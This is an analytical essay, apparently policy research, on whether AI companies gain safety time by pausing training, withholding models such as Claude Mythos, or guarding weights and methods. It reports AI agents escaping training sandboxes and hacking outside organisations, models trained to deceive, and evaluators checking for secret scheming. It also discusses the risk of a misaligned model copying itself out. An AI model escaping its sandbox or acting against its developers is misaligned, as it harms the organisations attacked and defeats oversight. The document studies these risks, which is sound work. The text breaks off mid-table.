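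Supporters of the change can reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that a company would break under pressure. Amodei instead points to Anthropic's conduct, saying it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission. thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

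Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run fits either view. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company was trying to meet a higher standard. None of the three promises about competitors obviously required the delay, so Anthropic held back further than it had publicly committed to, but a rival reading the policy in October could not have counted on Anthropic to do so.

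## What happened when leaders held back?

A proper test of the arguments about a lone slowdown would need a company with a known lead that chose to hold back for a known time while its rivals carried on. No real case fits, because companies rarely know how far ahead they are and often hold back because something has gone wrong. Most of what outsiders know about why a company held back, and what it lost by doing so, comes from the company itself. The cases are still useful as rough tests, because their dates are mostly known and sometimes rule out an explanation.

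### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. TechTrenches notes that Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built it. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. But two Brown University researchers had already published a replica in August, built from OpenAI's description of its method, so OpenAI's restraint kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

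When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the staged release worked or the danger was small to begin with.

By Anthropic's account, it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI was developing a rival chatbot in parallel, and it can't have copied Claude, which was unreleased. On 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which drew millions of users and set off a commercial race among the large technology companies. Anthropic released Claude three and a half months later, in March 2023. Its restraint may have delayed the arrival of a popular chatbot by a few months, but OpenAI's launch determined how long the delay lasted.

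### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In April, Mythos Preview finished the British AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten runs. By May, the institute had reported the same result for GPT-5.5.

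Identical scores don't prove that the models were equally good, because a model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But both models could sometimes complete the whole attack.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't match Mythos by copying it. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, takes large numbers of prompts, and only a few partners had access to Mythos. TechTrenches reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day of the announcement, but OpenAI released its model 16 days later, far too soon to have collected outputs, trained on them and tested the result. Even if OpenAI had heard about Mythos in February, it would have had at most twelve weeks before its own release, less than the three months that Epoch AI allows for a training run alone.

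The announcement may still have led OpenAI to release its model earlier or adjust the last stage of training. The two companies also hire from the same pool of researchers, so some of the same ideas probably went into both models long before February. But OpenAI must have done most of the work before it had anything to copy, which makes it a parallel rival in this case.

#### How much time did the public gain?

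When a rival is advancing in parallel, a leader that pauses alone or withholds a product gains the world at most as much time as its lead. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months, but OpenAI released a comparable model eight to twelve weeks after Anthropic first had Mythos. If Anthropic could have sold Mythos immediately, withholding it delayed public access to this level of hacking skill by eight to twelve weeks.

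Companies need time to test a new model, however, so Anthropic probably couldn't have released Mythos in February. If it would otherwise have released Mythos on the day of the announcement, holding back delayed public access to such a model by only 16 days. After that, Anthropic was keeping a dangerous model off the market while a similar one was on sale.

Both figures are based on the assumption that GPT-5.5's customers could use the skill that the institute measured. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked most requests for help with hacking, the public gained more time than either figure indicates.

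The same limit applies to Chinese developers, who learn more from American models than OpenAI does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. It argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between them might hardly change. But that argument assumes all the American companies delay. When Anthropic held back alone, Chinese developers could still start learning from GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

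#### What the delay did for defenders

Anthropic also gave defenders the model before anyone else, and this benefit didn't end when GPT-5.5 came out, because a flaw that a partner repaired in April stayed repaired. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that the partners used Mythos to test and strengthen their defences, and that Amodei says the four months gave many companies time to prepare. To check his claim, outsiders would need to know how many flaws the partners repaired and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

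Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders who started work with Mythos in April therefore had about six months before a model that anybody could download came close. Most of that time came from the Chinese lag and would have existed without Anthropic's restraint, but early access let them make better use of it.

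Anthropic also used the delay to build stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, which were in place when it released the models in June. According to The Next Web, the White House then shut the release down. After that, Anthropic's own choices no longer determined who could use the model.

#### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Anthropic probably lost more of its lead in the market than in capability, since it could keep using the model internally. It had the stronger model first, but OpenAI began selling a comparable one five to ten weeks before Anthropic did.

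Amodei gave this account on 21 October, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year, including enormous orders for computing power and changes to its safety commitments, and suggested that it wanted to build superintelligence before anyone else. Amodei answered with nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The best-known account of the delay and its cost therefore comes from a chief executive defending his company, four months after the delay ended.

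Another item on his list is Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. He said they are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use the strictness as a selling point against Anthropic.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies found that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed one break-in on 5 August, and on 18 September Google disclosed three from May.

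OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where a developer trains or tests a model. OpenAI later specified in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

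Anthropic revealed around the end of August that it had been pausing too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) makes it sound narrower. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers security work, and temporarily stopped developing new product features. The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before the work counted as finished.

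We can learn little from these pauses about what happens when one company stops alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost a few weeks at about the same time, so the gap between them may hardly have changed. Because Anthropic disclosed its pause only afterwards, its rivals could not respond while it was happening.

The companies also had less choice than a leader that stops because its next model might be dangerous. If AI agents keep escaping from a sandbox, the developer has to fix the sandbox before it can safely continue, whatever its rivals are doing. Pausing for that reason is closer to a repair than to the restraint at issue in arguments about a short lead.

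Despite the repairs in August, another agent escaped from a training sandbox at OpenAI in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This time the company paused both training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

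### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Like Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI was withholding a model it had already built, but it worried about what the model might do by itself, while Anthropic had mainly feared what people might do with Mythos.

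The gap in OpenAI's releases lasted 50 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released its first Gemini 4 model of the month the next day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The launch attracted little attention in a busy news week. In *AI #196*, thezvi wrote that it had got lost "in all this" and that he had not yet had time to review its abilities.

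What OpenAI gave up by shelving GPT-6.1 depends on what GPT-6.2 is. If GPT-6.2 is GPT-6.1 with the faults repaired, OpenAI delayed the model by seven weeks. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 separately in the meantime, it gave up some sales but little or no progress.

OpenAI stayed in the leading group after holding back three times in six weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Kan and colleagues' tests of professional work and second on the Intelligence Index at its release. There are several possible explanations. The pauses were short, they stopped only some of the work, and Anthropic was pausing during at least one of them. OpenAI may also have been further ahead in July than anybody outside knew, and lost some of that lead. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how good each company's unreleased models were in July and in November.

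### The six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run is closer to the kind of restraint at issue. Lotz reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one was about to happen prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

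Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and more than all of a one-month lead. Nobody has published a measurement of how far ahead Anthropic was in November, and it may not have been ahead at all.

These comparisons would give the actual delay only if all of Anthropic's research had stopped. But smaller projects continue and should make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even a complete six-week stop would delay the company by less than six weeks if it kept adding chips. If research speed doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a six-week halt a year before the threshold delays the leader by about three weeks.

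*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose computer model of AI progress predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the postponed run should produce a better model than it would have in November.

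If Lifland is right, the delay can't have reduced Anthropic's lead by much, and it hasn't given the world much more time before AI becomes dangerous. This weakens both sides' claims about the delay. Its benefit depends on whether Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment.

#### Can anyone check it?

TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe there was a delay. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said that it had recently postponed a pretraining run "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even TechTrenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

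The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. A month later, Amodei's essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Anthropic had reasons beyond safety to publicise the delay. It had raised about $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have repeatedly appeared around the time of a product launch or a round of financing, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

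The cost is unclear from the share price. It rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't worried, but index funds had to buy the shares that same day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding them.

Customers would hardly have noticed the postponed training run, since Anthropic kept releasing new models during the autumn. Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until it could better detect misuse, according to TechTrenches. Withholding models is more like the Mythos delay because it costs sales now, while the postponed training run will affect products only later.

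### The 14-day wait

The second measure Anthropic announced on 30 November may have a larger effect, although it sounds smaller. For 14 days, Anthropic keeps a new frontier model out of research on more capable successors, but may still use it for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

A single wait slows research only slightly, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make their work 20 percent faster, they lose two to three days of work. But the wait recurs with every new frontier model, and the loss grows as AI does more of the research. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period when AI takes over research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

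Lifland also modelled the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He estimates that if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these medians are very uncertain. He supports the wait but thinks it should be longer.

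The rule is harder to check than the training delay. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that its announcement mentions no outside check on the 14 days and no published log of who used the new model. Safety research is also hard to separate from other work, even in good faith. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment work and also make the model more useful for building its successor.

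### How rivals responded

OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level. OpenAI announced no new delay. It cited its September pause as the reason it wants shared standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

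The statement could make future cases easier to judge, because OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ", and thezvi reports that OpenAI has asked other companies to publish theirs. If they did so on comparable text, and included unreleased models, outsiders could see how far apart the companies were before one of them held back and how the gap changed afterwards. Outsiders now have to infer this from release dates and public benchmarks.

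The effect of Anthropic's delay on its position will not be visible for some time. Pretraining will start in January at the earliest. If the run takes about three months, the model won't be ready before April 2027, and by then its rivals will have had time to release new models.

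## Can a leader lengthen its lead through security and secrecy instead?

A leader that pauses uses up its lead. It could try to lengthen the lead, and so have more time to be careful later, by giving rivals less to learn from or steal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the leading American labs guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. If China obtained the key methods, or the weights of a model that could do AI research, he argued, the United States would have to race through the most dangerous stage with no time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would leave that time.

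Aschenbrenner was writing about one country's lead over another, but a single company's nearest rivals are in the same country and worked out most of what they know on their own.

### What a leader can withhold

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief can run the model without training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in the field now use as a common scale. A company at SL1 can keep out amateurs. At SL3 it can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and at SL4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. SL5 is for a company that is a top-priority target for one of the strongest states. Even at SL5, RAND expects only that the defences could plausibly stop most attempts.

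Weights are at least large, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the company lets no more than a megabyte a second leave the servers holding the model, a thief needs almost 12 days to copy it out, and the company has that long to notice. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article from spring 2026, Anthropic limits outgoing traffic this way and also lets computers run only approved programs.

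Theft of a model's weights could wipe out most of a lead at once. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and steals the leader's newest model a few weeks after it is trained. The company is then only a few weeks behind, and can retrain the model, use it for research and study it for clues about how the leader built it. But it doesn't get the leader's chips or staff, so it would begin to fall behind again unless it could steal the next model too. Protecting weights prevents this sudden loss but doesn't lengthen the lead.

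Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to cover them. A useful idea may fit on a single page, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works on it. They found 44 ways to obtain such an idea. The experts they consulted thought spying through people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Ideas also often leak without spying, when an employee lets a method slip in a conversation or a conference talk.

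Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only the part of the work they need to know. The two lowest levels of protection amount to good practice. The middle level adds formal classification of information, programmes to catch insider threats, and networks split into separate parts. The top two may require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

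Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft or leaks could give an adversary years of progress, which could happen if the adversary starts years behind. A Chinese developer that is four to nine months behind can gain at most that much by catching up, though it might then use what it had learned to get ahead.

A company can easily withhold its model's outputs, but those outputs are what it sells. To keep rivals from training on them, which is called distillation, it can check who its customers are, close suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or keep the model off the market. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't watch the leaders, which is the clearest available figure for what rivals gain this way. The estimate covers more than distillation, which Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee was far from the only factor. It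 also assumes that every American company becomes harder to follow.

A company can also keep quiet about having found something that works. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after the announcement, and might have needed longer if OpenAI had said nothing. But a company can't sell a model without revealing roughly what it can do, and it can easily reveal information by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic made information about Claude Mythos Preview public earlier than it intended by misconfiguring its content management system.

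### How many months could secrecy add?

Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader gives a rough answer. The table shows the leader's lead over three kinds of rival a year after it halves the rate at which its ideas leak. The last column also assumes that the security measures slow the leader's own work by a tenth.

| Rival | Share of its progress that comes from the leader | Lead now | Lead in a year if leaks halve | Lead in a year if leaks halve and the leader is a tenth slower |
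|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent follower | 80% | 6 months | 9.3 months | 8.5 months |
| Close competitor | 10% | 2 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Parallel rival | None | 2 months | 2 months | 0.8 months |

*Illustrative numbers, not a forecast. Without any change, each lead would stay as it is now.*

Secrecy works well against the dependent follower. The lead grows by more than three months, and the follower also catches up more slowly once the leader stops. After a year of secrecy, the leader could pause for about 21 months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 months today. Against the close competitor, the leader gains two weeks, or loses two weeks if the measures slow its own work by a tenth.

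In the same model, if the dependent follower stole the leader's newest AI model today and the leader carried on at full speed, the lead would fall from six months to zero. It would grow back to 3.3 months after half a year and 4.8 months after a year.

An American company in late 2026 faces all three kinds of rival. Its nearest rival is probably another American company, so a longer lead over China would do little for a company that wanted to pause alone. That lead would help more if the American companies slowed down together.

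One company also can't halve the leaks to China by itself unless it has methods that nobody else has. If Chinese developers learned equally from four American companies, and one sealed itself off completely, the developers would lose only a quarter of what they learn.

### What secrecy did for the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is from 1940. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had found that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided that graphite was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Secrecy mattered so much because publishing the result would have corrected the Germans' mistake.

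The American bomb project was less successful at keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, then an ally. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. If he is right, espionage shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four.

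The precedent is of little use for judging a race between American AI companies, whose researchers change jobs and read the same papers, and whose best models are on sale. It is more relevant to the lead over China, because a determined state may steal what it wants even from a project with military security, and the theft can save it years. The two cases also show that the value of a secret depends on whether the rival would have found the answer anyway.

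### How well do the companies protect their secrets?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated its security at the bottom of its own scale. The companies have improved since. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put in place protections meant to stop most attackers, though not state programmes that specifically targeted it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in spring 2026 that the frontier companies were broadly at SL3.

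Others rate the labs' security less favourably. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4, but stressed that no lab states its level publicly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most labs at SL2 or SL3, and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a great deal of money. These are the judgements of informed individuals, and an outside audit could give a very different answer.

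Recent incidents suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Besides the leak about Mythos, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The group that reached Mythos without permission in April used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and they exposed ordinary carelessness more than weakness against sophisticated spies.

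Since then Anthropic has delayed a training run partly to secure the weights, and the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest security level into a standard companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), asked for a law that would require strong security for weights, regular test attacks, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers. A law would help because security is expensive, and a company that pays for it alone gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

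### Security that slows the leader

At the lower levels, good security takes little time from research. At the top levels it changes how everybody works, because researchers make progress by talking to one another and compartmentalisation limits those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for ideas than for weights, because a company can't lock up what its staff know the way it can lock up a file.

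If top-level security (SL5) slowed a company's research by a quarter, a two-month lead over a rival that kept to the original pace would be gone in eight months. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a company would need SL5 to be sure of safety, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would force it to hurry. Security teams at the labs seem to agree in practice, since they are trying to strengthen protection without slowing development.

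A cheaper course is to protect the most dangerous models first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stricter rules for models that companies use only internally. Some of these models lack safeguards because staff need to test them that way, and researchers have deliberately trained others to deceive or cheat to study this behaviour. A thief would gain more from one of these than from the version on sale. The article also recommends asking staff which restrictions they would accept, since people who dislike the new rules can take their knowledge to a competitor.

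Protecting model weights is worthwhile even if it adds nothing to the lead. It keeps powerful models without safeguards away from criminals, and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. A rival working independently two months behind doesn't reduce either benefit much. The case for keeping methods secret is weaker, because secrecy is mainly meant to slow competitors, and it would hardly slow the nearest ones.

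### A lead that nobody spends

In the small model of a pause, the leader is 12 months from the danger threshold. Suppose secrecy has lengthened its lead from three months to nine. If it continues at full speed, it still crosses the threshold at month 12, as it would have with the shorter lead. If it pauses for nine months, it crosses at month 21. The longer lead allows a longer pause, but the extra time for safety work comes entirely from the pause.

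Even without a pause, secrecy gives the leader six more months as the only one with the dangerous capability, because the nearest follower now reaches it at month 21 instead of month 15. The leader could use those months to help others prepare, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to defenders before releasing it. This helps against criminals and hostile states, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the leader's own system escapes control at month 12.

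Aschenbrenner assumed that the leader would use its margin to be careful, but the companies have promised little of the kind. Anthropic has promised to delay when it is in the lead, so a longer lead would in principle bind it for longer. However, the promise depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic is less likely to have that evidence if its competitors keep their secrets well. If every company locked down as advised, each might be unsure whether it was ahead, and none would have to delay.

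A secure lead may also encourage a company to go faster. An executive who knows China is 15 months behind has more time to spend on safety, but also has a product nobody else can sell and investors who want it released. Secrecy can make slowing down less risky for a company or country that intends to do it, but it can't replace slowing down.

### Kokotajlo's case against building in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy makes the dangers worse. He expected a leading company to keep its strongest systems to itself for months while they sped up its research, with only a small group knowing how advanced those systems were. Far fewer people would then be looking for signs of misalignment, and they would be under pressure to believe that nothing was wrong. The same small group would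 also make decisions that affected everyone, and nobody outside could object in time.

Kokotajlo once thought that a company should keep quiet about its progress because an announcement would make its rivals speed up. He changed his mind because he came to expect that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening whether or not the American public did. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from the public but not from the Soviet Union.

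The release of o1 gave DeepSeek a target and plausibly sped it up, which is some evidence against him. But OpenAI quickly matched Mythos, which suggests that he is right about the rivals that matter most to a company acting alone.

Part of what Kokotajlo feared has since happened. Anthropic had Mythos for about two months before telling the public, and its recent speed-up came from models it kept for internal use. Outsiders examine such models least, although the models often have access to the company's own systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to do more of this work inside companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing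 of the incident supports the argument.

In June Amodei warned that AI could give a government or another dangerous actor enormous power while bypassing democratic oversight, and that this could happen very quickly or in secret. Anthropic argues, in an essay about AI leadership in 2028, that the United States should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic hides its methods from China but tells the American public what its systems can do, and they conflict if it keeps everything secret.

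Kokotajlo objects mainly to hiding what systems can do and how the company controls them, which is no reason to leave the weights unguarded. A company could protect its weights and training methods and still announce when its internal models reached a dangerous level, what its tests had found and what had gone wrong. Rivals would learn from the announcement that such models were possible, a drawback Kokotajlo now thinks is small.

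### Trade secrets and the embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to reconcile the two aims, because they can see secrets without publishing them. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. Within weeks both companies were negotiating for more control than those statements implied. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

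Anthropic said that this description did not fit all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information.

The most generous arrangement so far is Anthropic's with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

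METR still had no access to model architecture, the design of the network. The architecture is an obvious trade secret, but it may also matter for safety. Some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and an evaluator who doesn't know the design has to take the company's word about that. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report raised the same difficulty.

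Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological weapons, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

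Apollo's strongest protection is the right to describe its own limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

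The pilot was in dispute within three weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that this access covered the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more.

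Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so the dispute doesn't prove that trade secrets were the cause. Mowshowitz thinks they generally are. He wrote in December that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, and that this makes the arrangement expensive and annoying.

Secrecy rules can also discourage a company's staff from speaking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on confidential information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators may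 not learn which documents to read, even when they have access to the right ones.

Limits on evaluators also weaken the argument that a secret lead makes caution possible. If a company says it is using its lead for safety work, evaluators are the only outsiders who could confirm it, and they need to see how the company divides its chips and staff between safety and capabilities. The company may consider those figures a trade secret too.

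### Sharing safety methods and keeping the rest

Secrecy would have fewer drawbacks if companies could publish what makes AI safer and keep back what makes it more capable. Anthropic's strategy depends on doing something like this. Amodei expects other companies to adopt technical safety methods once somebody has published them, so a careful company that hid its safety methods would give up much of its influence.

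Some safety work is easy to share. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude was more prone than its own models to some of the tricks people use to get round safeguards. Each company learned about weaknesses in its models without learning how the other trained its own, and the public learned about those weaknesses too.

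Training methods are harder to separate, because a method that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because they wanted systems that did what people intended. It became one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, and so did much to start the commercial race.

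Sharing a safety method may still shorten the lead only slightly. If publishing it speeds up a rival's research by 1 percent, the rival gains about a week over two years. Giving up that week could be worthwhile even for a company with a one-month lead, if the method prevents a serious failure at the rival. Publishing a method that doubled the rival's speed would be much harder to justify. The company has to guess a method's effect before publishing it, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate how much the method would help rivals, because that would justify keeping it secret.

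Information is easier to share the less it has to do with the training process. A competitor can learn what to look for from descriptions of accidents, test results and signs of a misbehaving model without learning how to build a stronger one. Security methods are also worth sharing, and Anthropic plans to release some of its tools as open source. METR's redacted evidence was harder to share because it dealt with how AI speeds up the company's research, which is useful to anyone trying to copy it as well as to anyone judging the danger.

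For evidence of that sort, a company can let someone check a claim without seeing everything behind it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to hide their test questions, since a developer that knew them could train on them. A secure computer that neither side fully controls could run the evaluator's hidden tests on the developer's hidden model and release only the scores. That would work for a question with a measurable answer, such as whether a model can break into a given network, but to learn whether staff ignored a warning, evaluators would have to read the company's messages and talk to its employees.

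## Can one company's restraint bring the others along?

In most of the arithmetic so far, rivals don't react when the leader slows down. But a company might slow down partly in the hope that its rivals will too. If they did, a lead of one to three months would hardly matter, because nobody would be using the time to overtake. How likely that is depends on what the rivals want.

### Two games

Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or go on. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for your company, and the rival's payoffs mirror yours. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

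| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 4 | 0 |
| You go on | 5 | 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company earns one point more by continuing than by stopping, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 point each, although both would have got 4 if they had stopped. The second is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to stop as long as the other does.

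| Assurance game | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 4 | 0 |
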